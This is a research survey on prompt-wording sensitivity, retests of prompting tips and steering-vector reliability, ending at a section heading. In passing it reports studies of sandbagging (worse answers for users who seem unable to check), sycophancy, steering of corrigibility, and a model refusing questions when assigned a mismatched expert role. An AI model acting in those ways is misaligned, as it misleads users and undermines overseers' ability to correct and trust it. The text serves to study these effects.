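The scoring makes these numbers hard to interpret. Su and colleagues scored the open models by log-likelihood. For GPT-4o, they used a text pattern that searches the reply for a letter, after finding that the standard pattern misread replies. Hua and colleagues criticise both methods. A score of 33% on an exam with four options could mean that the model was nearly guessing, or that it answered in a form the pattern missed. The spread also depends on the benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B's was 23 points on MMLU but under 2 on ARC-Challenge.

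Some of their other evidence does point to a change inside the model. When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up an entry in a list, separating the examples with a line break instead of a space raised the attention on the right entry by 25%. They also found that adding a line that named the separator partly fixed the problem, raising Llama-3.1-70B's average on a common-sense quiz from 52% to 78%.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge replies instead of rigid matching, so "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" counted as the same answer. A second model rewrote each problem, and a third discarded rewrites that changed the correct answer. The study tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion weights, including Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with an average of about 20 rewrites per problem. Thakur and colleagues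 rewrote the question itself, for example by turning it into a story or addressing it to a chef, whereas Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions around it.

Phi-4 scored 93% on grade-school mathematics in the original wording, 38% in the "worst case" and 99% in the "best case". The worst case counts a problem only if the model gets it right in every wording, so 38% isn't the accuracy that any one prompt would produce. A model that is 95% accurate on each of 20 wordings, and whose mistakes are independent across wordings, would get only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the problems right in all 20, although its spread in the FormatSpread sense would be zero.

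In a test of how many rewrites an audit needs, 67% of problems changed between right and wrong at least once across all the rewrites. A single random rewrite changed the outcome on 30% of those, or about a fifth of all problems. Adding blank space made 12% of previously correct answers wrong, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 49%. The most damaging kinds of rewrite were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, which could help someone predict risk.

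Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more correct answers to rewording than they gain, while weak models tend to gain more. Much of this follows from the models' starting scores, since a model that gets 93% right can gain at most 7 points but can lose up to 93.

More worryingly, nobody checked the rewrites by hand. In one example, Phi-4 failed a problem after it was rewritten as questions, replying that there was not enough information. Such a reply would be correct if the rewrite had dropped a number the problem needed. When the researchers used different models for writing, checking and judging, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 46% to between 34% and 36%, but the order of the most fragile models hardly changed. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size depends on which models are used to measure it.

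### A mathematical account of sensitivity

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain why prompts with the same meaning can produce different outputs at all. They start from the fact that a layer's activation h determines the probability p of the next token, if the rest of the computation stays the same. Two equivalent prompts produce two activations, h₀ and h₁. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight line near one point, then gives

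log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which log p changes as each number in h₀ changes. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

as long as the straight-line approximation holds. To take invented numbers, a gradient of length 0.05 and a distance of 40 give a limit of 2. The second prompt could multiply or divide the token's probability by up to e² ≈ 7.4. It could also leave the probability unchanged, if the difference between the activations is at right angles to the gradient.

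Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 small models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with 4 billion weights. The models pushed equivalent prompts apart as they processed them, whereas image classifiers tend to pull pictures of the same kind of object together. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to keep the limit from rising.

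The account gives some rough predictions. Within a model family, models with a higher average limit also scored higher on an existing sensitivity measure, the share of prompt pairs on which a model answers one prompt correctly and the other incorrectly. Typing errors usually moved the activations furthest, followed by odd spacing and punctuation, then paraphrases. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether replacing words or reordering them moves the activations further.

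The upper limit shows how large a change in probability could be, but not which prompt will do better or by how much. Even a large change doesn't alter the answer if the same option remains the most likely. The approximation is also least reliable where the activations are far apart, which is where the limit is high. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear approximation may introduce errors in such complex functions.

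They present one experiment as causal evidence, in which they overwrote one prompt's activation with the other's at a chosen layer and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 (a factor of about 12) to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the model, and to 0.73 (a factor of about 2) when they did it three quarters of the way through. This confirms that the difference passes through those activations. But copying one prompt's activation into the other's run should make the outputs more alike under almost any theory, so the experiment is weak evidence for the Taylor expansion in particular.

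*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) looks for a behavioural rule instead. Across 132,000 prompt variations, prompts that performed better on average were also more stable when their style changed, and the stable ones tended to contain specialist terms and explicit instructions to act. Prompt writers can use this rule without access to activations, though part of the pattern may arise because scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary.

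### Training models to ignore the wording

If a model is too sensitive to phrasing, its developer could train it on many phrasings of each instruction. Ordinary instruction training doesn't seem to be enough. According to *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026), earlier work shows that such training raises average performance but leaves prompt sensitivity largely intact.

Su and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with randomly chosen separators and reported no improvement. Their tables suggest this was a poor test. After ordinary training on the same data, the model's MMLU score varied by only 1.2 points across the 30 separator characters, so there was little sensitivity left to remove. After training with random separators, it varied by 2.2 points.

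In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained four models from two families and found that 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between phrasing and example. A phrasing that helped with one question often hurt with another, and few phrasings were best or worst throughout, so searching for one best prompt can't remove most of the variability. The result fits the human grading by Hua and colleagues, in which averages held steady while individual answers changed.

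Sadrieh traces part of the trouble to training. Each phrasing nudges every weight up or down, and for 57% of the weights at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the nudges, so opposing ones partly cancel. For example, if three phrasings push a weight by +3, +2 and −1, the average is about 1.3. Sadrieh's two methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, discard some of the nudges, find the majority direction among the rest, and average only the nudges in that direction. If the first step discards none of the three nudges, these methods average only +3 and +2, which gives 2.5.

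When training could change all of a model's weights, these methods nearly halved the variance on individual examples with little loss of accuracy. Adding more phrasings to the training data gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variance. Methods that penalise a model for giving different outputs, or forming different internal representations, when the phrasing changes reduced the variance only on data like the training data. The evidence that training for prompt-independence partly works comes from one study of four models.

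### What remains in the strongest models

In the best measurements of leading commercial models on questions with checkable answers, changing the instructions still changes average accuracy by less than 2 points, and typing errors change it by several. The effect may be much larger on open-ended writing. There is little evidence on models released in 2026.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports the tightest result, using 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9% with no special prompt, 98.0% with an expert persona and 97.8% with a constrained format. For both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, statistical tests established that every pair of conditions was equivalent to within 2 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, and the tests didn't establish equivalence for the small models in the study. But a model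 at 98% has almost no room to improve, and the results don't show how the same models would behave on harder questions.

*Brittlebench* (2026) introduced typing errors and changed the spacing in prompts, which lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open models did, though it was fairly robust to padding added to the prompt. GPT-5, set to do minimal reasoning, had the largest drops despite a high starting accuracy.

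*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade software that turns questions into database queries. The model's agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across five prompts. The paper calls the model stable because the confidence intervals overlap. But with only 234 items, the intervals are wide, and the data are compatible with either no effect or a substantial one. Some of the prompts also differ in more than wording, for example in whether they tell the model to reason step by step.

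The newest models appear in *AlienBench* (2026), which asks them to imagine a creature from another planet and scores how far its structure departs from the familiar. Each model wrote ten responses to each of five rewordings of the original prompt, labelled A to E. Counting the original as well, each model's average score varied across the six wordings by 1.6 to 2.9 points:

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Spread | Average of all six |
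|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.80 (B) | 6.57 (A) | 2.77 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.20 (original) | 5.40 (A) | 2.20 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.13 (D) | 5.07 (C) | 2.94 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.80 (E) | 3.43 (A) | 1.63 | 2.4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads clearly with the original wording, scoring 4.26, but Gemini 3.8 Flash leads narrowly under D and GPT-6 Astra under E. Averaged over all six wordings, Claude's lead over Gemini shrinks from 1.06 to 0.22. With only ten responses, chance could account for many of the smaller changes. Chance is less likely to explain the effect of wording A, which raised the score of all four models. But the wordings also differ slightly in meaning, which in a creative task may be enough to change what a good answer looks like. Wording A uses "organism", which could be a plant or a microbe, while wording E uses "creature", and wording C adds that the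 creature "evolved".

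## Repeat tests of popular prompting advice

Many prompting guides tell users to ask for step-by-step thinking, cast the model as an expert, or mention that a career depends on the answer. Some of this advice comes from papers that reported large gains, and other researchers have since repeated the tests.

If a repeat test finds no gain, there are two main explanations. The original gain may have come from luck or selective reporting, which makes the new result a failed replication. Or the phrase may have helped older models but newer ones do as well without it, in which case the effect has expired. Either way, anyone using a current model can ignore the phrase. But an expired finding was true of the models it came from, so a prompt writer could have relied on it for a while.

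Researchers can tell an expired effect from a mistaken original result by retesting the original model, if it is still available. Suppose a phrase added 15 points to a 2022 model's accuracy but adds nothing to a 2026 model's. If the 2022 model still gains 15 points on fresh questions, the effect has expired. If it gains nothing, the original result was probably wrong.

### Five techniques on six models

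Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested five prompting techniques on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They drew their questions from five reasoning benchmarks, which contained many faulty items. A simple program found punctuation problems in 10.9% of CommonsenseQA questions. Other items lacked necessary information or had wrong answers. They therefore picked 150 sound questions from each benchmark by hand, 750 in all. They graded the replies with software, GPT-4o and manual checks.

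| Technique | What the prompt adds | What the original study reported | Average change in the repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy up by 36% on average | 0% |
| Expert role | A description of a relevant expert | Better answers from GPT-4 in 48.5% of comparisons | +1% |
| Emotional appeal | A sentence such as "This is very important to my career" | A headline gain of 115% | +1% |
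| Sandbagging | A biography of a highly or poorly educated user | Worse answers for the less educated user | −1% for both biographies |
| Re-reading | The question a second time | Accuracy up by 2.5% to 2.9% | A significant gain for the two Llama 3 models only |

Sandbagging is a suspected fault in which a model gives worse answers to people who seem unable to check them.

At 80% accuracy on 750 questions, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 2 points for one model and less than 1 point for all six together. The study would clearly have detected a gain of the size reported for chain-of-thought. But it could easily have missed a 2.7-point gain from re-reading in any one model, so the results for the GPT models don't contradict the original study.

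Vaugrante and colleagues blame the missing gains on poor benchmarks, unclear methods, unreliable grading and changes in the models. I don't expect one explanation to cover all five techniques, and their evidence suggests none does.

For emotional appeals, the original study's data are enough to explain the result. The study tested 11 emotional sentences and based its headline result on the best one. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged over all 11, the original gain shrank to 2.58% across all benchmarks. The effect did not fade over time; it was never as large as advertised.

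Both results could be right, because the expert-role study measured the quality of answers as judged by a language model, whereas the repeat test measured whether answers were correct.

Chain-of-thought prompting is the best candidate for advice that once worked but no longer does. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that newer models reason in steps by default, and GPT-4o already wrote 531 characters per answer without the chain-of-thought phrase. Adding the phrase raised this to 931 characters and changed accuracy by 0.01%. GPT-3.5 benefited more than GPT-4o, as we would expect if newer models need the phrase less, but neither gain was statistically significant. The researchers didn't rerun GPT-3, one of the models in the original study, so they couldn't confirm that the phrase had once helped.

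### How the pass mark changes the verdict

Researchers at the Wharton School have published four reports on prompting advice. In the first, *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt. They then had to decide how many of the 100 answers must be right for a model to pass a question.

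They tried pass marks of 51, 90 and 100 correct answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much larger a share of questions each model passed when the prompt specified the form of the answer ("The correct answer is...") than when it didn't.

| Correct answers needed | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | +8.6 (significant) | +12.1 (significant) |
| At least 90 | +5.6 (borderline) | +10.1 (significant) |
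| At least 51 | +1.5 (not significant) | −1.5 (not significant) |

A reader would conclude from the top row alone that specifying the format matters a lot, and from the bottom row alone that it doesn't matter. Suppose a model gets a question right 97 times without the format instruction and 100 times with it. The instruction turns a fail into a pass at the highest pass mark and makes no difference at the two lower ones. A model would also fail at the highest mark if the scoring software misread a single reply, so part of the gain may come from clearer replies rather than better answers.

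The right pass mark depends on the use. A company that asks a model five times and takes the majority answer needs the model to be right more often than not, while a hospital that asks once about a drug dose needs a pass mark close to 100%.

Meincke and colleagues also report that neither model significantly beat random guessing at the highest pass mark, but this comparison is too harsh. They set the guessing rate at 25% because each question has four options. A model that guessed afresh each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row. Only a model that guessed once per question and repeated that guess would pass a quarter of the questions.

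### Why a tip can seem to work

The same report compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". At the 51% pass mark, GPT-4o mini passed 6.6 percentage points more questions with "please", a significant difference. GPT-4o passed 4.0 percentage points more with the order, which wasn't significant. The differences at the higher pass marks weren't significant either.

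The choice of phrase mattered far more on individual questions. GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 points between the two phrases on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. With 100 trials per phrase, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so chance can't explain differences this large. But the ten largest differences in each direction nearly cancel, together moving the average over all 198 questions by only 0.4 points.

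To see how this misleads people, take two questions with invented success rates and the same differences:

| | Without the tip | With the tip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 20% | 81% | +61 points |
| Question 2 | 85% | 22% | −63 points |
| Average | 52.5% | 51.5% | −1 point |

A careful user who tests the tip 100 times on question 1 will find a huge gain. The gain is real and repeatable on that question, but the user would be wrong to expect it on question 2.

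Most people try a tip only once, which isn't enough to distinguish its effect from chance. Suppose 1,000 users each have a question that the model answers correctly half the time, with or without the tip. Each user asks once without the tip and once with it. On average, 250 of them will see a wrong answer become right, and 250 will see a right answer become wrong. If the users who saw an improvement are more likely to post about it, the tip will gain a good reputation even though it has no effect.

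The second report tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to think step by step. According to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, this brought modest average gains in ordinary models but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, gained only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer. The third report tested threats and offers of a tip, and found no significant improvement on difficult benchmarks. Performance on some individual questions again changed dramatically, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions would be affected.

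Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, give some reason to think that prediction is possible. They put short emotional sentences in front of questions from six benchmarks. The average effects were mostly tiny. On grade-school mathematics, for example, a DeepSeek model scored 95.0% without a prefix and between 94.6% and 95.4% with one expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. Prefixes written by graduate students had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model* (2026) reports changes in factual accuracy of less than 2%.

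Zhao and colleagues then trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question. It matched or beat the average of the fixed emotions on all five benchmarks they tried, so an emotion's effect on a single question seems partly predictable. But any six prefixes would give such a network something to choose from. Without a comparison network that picks among six neutral sentences, we can't tell whether emotion contributed to the gain.

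### What an expert role changes

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the fourth Wharton report, tested advice that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all given in their guides. The researchers told six models that they were world-class experts in various fields, laypeople, young children or toddlers. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered the 198 GPQA questions and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 25 times per prompt.

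No expert role reliably improved any model's results on GPQA, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain there came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which added 9.8 points. With dozens of comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8.9 points from an engineering role, but the other five models gained nothing significant from expert roles. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was assigned expertise in a field that didn't match the question, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 trials, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

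Every prompt, including the baseline, also told the model that it was "a very intelligent assistant". The test therefore compared an expert with an intelligent assistant rather than with a model given no role, which may have hidden a benefit of the expert role. This probably matters little, since Meincke and colleagues found no noticeable change in average performance when they removed the sentence.

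Earlier research on personas often lacked a proper baseline. *Principled Personas* reviews 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying the version, and some included no condition without a persona. Papers missing that condition can't establish that using a persona is better than using none, only that one persona beats another.

The paper's own tests, on nine open models and 27 tasks, gave more favourable results than Wharton's. The best results came from roles written for each question. With moderately specialised versions of these roles, Llama-3.1-70B improved significantly on 37% of the tasks and got significantly worse on none. However, another language model wrote each role after reading the question, and might produce a role like "expert in Minoan civilization". Such a role also identifies the question's topic, which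 could itself explain the improvement, as with the physics expert earlier.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate knowledge from presentation. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that even their shortest expert roles lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and the longest lowered it to 66.3%. On open-ended tasks, roles raised a judge's scores for writing and for extracting information but lowered them for coding. A "safety monitor" role raised the refusal rate on one set of jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%.

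*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested role prompts on GPT-4o mini with 1,140 open-ended questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers out of five. Giving the model a role suited to each question raised the score for depth from 3.64 to 3.92, lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55, and barely changed accuracy. The overall average hid both changes, moving only from 4.39 to 4.38. Roles helped slightly when people wanted advice, for example about chest pain, and hurt when they wanted an explanation, for example of how interest rates affect inflation.

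Giving a model a role can make it follow other instructions less reliably, which a judge of style may not notice. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, ran role-play requests from real conversations with and without the role on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They added rules that a program could check, such as a ban on commas. Roles lowered compliance with these rules by 17 to 30 points in every model. Expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points in four Qwen3.5 models and by 8 in GPT-5.4, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

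This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' conclusion that roles help models follow a requested format. Different measurements may explain the conflict. A judge can reward an email for having a subject line and a polite opening, while a program checks only whether it contains a comma. A company that wants a more authoritative tone may benefit from giving the model a role, but it should check separately whether the replies still obey its rules.

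### Whether the old effects have expired

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported large gains on arithmetic. The gains held up with different examples, annotators and models, though only models above a certain size benefited. A null result on a model that already reasons in steps doesn't refute these results. The second Wharton report found smaller gains in reasoning models than in ordinary ones, which is roughly what we should see if training has already taught reasoning models to work in steps.

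The case that the advice has expired is weaker for expert roles. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication, that people had expected personas to help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today". That may be true, but the Wharton tests can't show it because they included no models from that period.

Researchers better understand the limits of another technique, repeating the question. Attention blocks bring in information only from earlier tokens, so repeating the whole prompt lets every part of the second copy draw on all of the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. When they told the models not to reason, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. Their standard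 of significance was lenient, but chance alone would produce only about three or four significant improvements and as many significant declines.

Two further results support their explanation. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so length alone isn't the cause. The gains were also larger when the answer options came before the question, which is where a first reading should be least useful if the explanation is right. When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt produced only five wins, one loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues point out that models often restate the question when they reason, which would make a second copy redundant. This could also be why re-reading did so little for most of the models that Vaugrante and colleagues tested, since they had left the models free to reason. The effect hasn't simply expired with newer models,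 but depends on whether the model reasons before answering, which a user can check.

A direct way to test whether prompting advice expires is to compare older and newer models on the same tasks. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) did this for writing Python functions, repeating part of an earlier study by Khojah and colleagues. Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's average from about 82 correct functions out of 195 to 90, but GPT-4o's only from 83 to 85. The trend was the opposite in the Qwen family, where the examples led Qwen2 to write four fewer correct functions and Qwen2.5 about two more.

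They conclude that techniques age differently in different model families. The numbers are at best weak evidence for this, because the differences are only a handful of functions and the paper reports no significance tests. Their Mistral comparison also uses models of very different sizes, 7 billion and 123 billion weights, so its results could reflect size as well as age.

The study includes a rare check on reproducibility as well, since Khojah and colleagues had also tested GPT-4o on these functions:

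| Prompt for GPT-4o | Original study | Repeat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 47.7% | 42.3% | −5.4 points |
| With two examples | 51.6% | 43.6% | −8.0 points |
| With step-by-step thinking | 47.2% | 41.0% | −6.2 points |

The order of the three prompts stayed the same, but every score fell, and the benefit of the examples shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3. An unannounced change to the hosted model could have caused this, as could the limit that Rudyk and colleagues set on reply length. A prompt writer who relied on the original results would still choose the right prompt but would overestimate the gain from the examples.

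More elaborate techniques may lose their value even faster. *What Survives the Next Model?* (Salsabil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared the published results of 35 tools built around language models, all from a 2026 software engineering conference, with those of a single prompt per tool to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another model wrote each prompt from the tool's paper, and nobody tuned it. The prompts beat 13 of the tools outright and had mixed results against 9 more. They beat all three tools that generated many candidate solutions and selected the best, but lost to most of those that supplied specialised knowledge, such as facts from an automatic analysis of the code.

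This shows that a new model can be a better choice than an old model with a clever technique. It doesn't show that the technique has stopped helping, because Salsabil and colleagues didn't run the original tools with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Instead, they tested a second prompt that described each tool's method as a list of steps. It did better than the plain prompt for 12 tools and worse for 14, with mixed results for the other 9. But a written description can't run a program or analyse code, so a tool that did worse than the plain prompt might still have improved the newer model.

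## Controlled tests of steering vectors

Researchers who repeated the early experiments have largely confirmed that steering vectors usually shift a model's average behaviour in the intended direction. They have been less sure how often a vector works on individual inputs, and whether a direction unrelated to the concept would have worked nearly as well.

### Building a vector from pairs of answers

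Most of these tests use contrastive activation addition. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) applied this method to Llama 2 Chat in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* to try to increase or decrease seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (willingness to let people change the model).

The recipe starts from questions with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. For corrigibility, a question might ask whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The researchers run the model on the question twice, once with "A" already filled in as the answer and once with "B". Each time they record the activation at the answer letter. They then subtract the activation for the opposite answer, h⁻, from the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour, h⁺, and average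 the differences over all the questions:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here is an example with three questions and invented activations of only two numbers each:

| Question | h⁺ | h⁻ | h⁺ − h⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (1, 5) | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Average | | | (2, 0) |

The first number is higher for the positive answer every time, so it remains in v. The second goes up once and down once, so it averages out. Anything else that always accompanies the positive answer also remains. For example, if the positive answer were always "A", v would partly represent having written "A".

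To choose a layer, the researchers added the vector at each layer in turn, with strengths of −1 and 1, and kept the layer where the answers changed most. This was layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They chose the layer using the same kind of held-out questions that they used to measure the effect, which probably makes the effect look slightly larger than it is.

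Finally, they add αv at every token after the user's prompt. Large values of α made the writing worse, so they kept α moderate. In the larger model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 45% at α = −1, 57% without steering and 83% at α = 1. The sycophancy vector worked less well. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 56%, 63% and 60% at the same strengths, so adding the vector slightly reduced sycophancy. The vectors also affected free text. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the smaller model's reply called it a great idea at α = 2 and warned about sugar and fat at α = −2.

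### How a positive average hides failures

All of those figures are averages over 50 questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at the questions one by one. For each question, they subtracted the score (logit) of the negative answer from that of the positive answer, measured this gap at several strengths α, and fitted a straight line to the results. The line's slope is the steerability, or how much the gap grows when α rises by one.

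Suppose we steer a model towards sycophancy on four questions, with these invented gaps:

| Question | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Average | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

On question 4, the vector has the opposite of the intended effect, even though the bottom row looks like a success. Tan and colleagues call such an input anti-steerable. If A and B are the only possible answers, the chance of the sycophantic one is 88% at a gap of 2 and 12% at a gap of −2.

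Steerability also doesn't measure whether the model's answer changes. If the gap starts at −8 and the steerability is 3, the gap is still −3.5 at α = 1.5, and the model almost always gives the same answer as before.

### Forty datasets and two models

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets, most of them about a model's stated beliefs, personality or attitude to its own situation. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Unlike Panickssery and colleagues, they added the vector only at the last token, and they chose the layer using a separate set of questions.

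On every dataset, steerability varied widely between questions and was negative for some of them. On several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that their slope was negative, whether it was −0.01 or −3. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would presumably push about half the inputs each way, so a share near half could just mean that the vector captured nothing. This fits the datasets where typical steerability was close to zero. But on some datasets, such as one about preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones, the questions fell into two clusters well away from zero, so the vector had real effects, which went the wrong way for some questions.

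Choosing the wrong layer doesn't explain the weak results. When the researchers searched again for the best layer on the datasets where steering worked worst, it was nearly always the one they had used.

The answer letters explain part of the variation between questions. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the positive answer, and whether "Yes" or "No" did, so neither should have ended up in the vector. Even so, the vector for one corrigibility dataset worked better when the positive answer was B, and the vector for a self-awareness dataset worked better when it was A. Randomising balances the letters in the examples that are averaged to make the vector, but the model can still respond differently to that vector depending on which letter marks the positive answer. These biases explained a large share of the variation on some datasets, but on others they left most of it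 unexplained.

The researchers then kept the same vectors and changed the prompts, for example by adding "You believe you are being watched by humans" to a question about secrecy. Datasets that were easy to steer with the ordinary prompt tended to stay easy to steer, with a rank correlation between the two conditions of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The vectors were somewhat weaker on average with the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. They carried over slightly better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a little unfortunate, since people mostly want to use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

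Steerability in one model predicted steerability in the other fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. It was also highly correlated across models when they added Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b, but four models are still a small basis for that conclusion, and the study used only multiple-choice questions.

### What later work has confirmed

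Later work has also found that the effect of steering varies between inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types had a positive effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. No type was clearly best, although the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions. The geometry of the training activations also helped predict which vectors would work well.

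One reason for the variation may be that the same α steers some tokens more strongly than others. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds, in seven models, that the concepts it tested depend mainly on an activation's direction and hardly at all on its length. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of length 10 turns the activation by 45 degrees, but the same vector turns an activation of length 50 by only about 11 degrees. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists the related hypothesis that inputs need different amounts of steering, so one fixed strength is too little for some and too much for others.

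Some evidence suggests that a vector's average effect repeats on new questions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied contrastive activation addition to the original seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Raj fixed each vector's layer and strength using one set of questions, then measured its effect on another set in a single attempt. The rank correlation between the effects on the two sets was 0.945.

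Side effects were harder to keep within limits. Raj selected steering strengths expected to lower the model's accuracy on three general benchmarks by no more than a set limit, then checked both the behaviour and the benchmarks on fresh questions. When the limit was 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the settings passed both checks, compared with 72.7% when it was 3 points.

The first of these figures partly reflects how strict the check was. To pass, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy had to stay within the 1-point limit. If a harmless vector changes 4% of 1,500 answers, with right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes equally likely, the interval extends about 1 point either side of the measured change, and the vector would fail roughly half the time on a single benchmark. A setting can therefore fail even if its true effect on accuracy is within the limit.

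### A vector that follows the letter

The answer letters caused a more serious problem than extra variation. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. In these questions, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters, so that A might mean expected. A vector meant to push the model towards "expected" should then favour A, but if it still favours C, it is steering towards the old answer label.

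The vectors mostly followed the old labels rather than the intended meanings. With the original letters, they raised the target answer's advantage by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. After the researchers reassigned the letters so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the push towards the old labels was 3.00 and towards the intended meanings −0.33. The old labels had the larger effect under all five reassignments. When the options became X, Y and Z, a vector built to favour C favoured Z, even if Z was no longer on the bottom line, so it seems to have captured something like "the third label".

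On a set of moral judgements, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter label. But Gao and colleagues added these vectors at middle layers, whereas for the questions about social norms they used a layer about three quarters of the way through the model. They also found that label-following appears mainly at later layers, so the difference between the tasks may come partly from the layer.

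A vector that pushes towards "the third label" would pass any test that keeps the original letters, however many questions the test includes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a similar result. When the output labels were changed, the unsteered models switched to the new ones, but the steering vector's effect did not reverse to match.

### Where to read the activations

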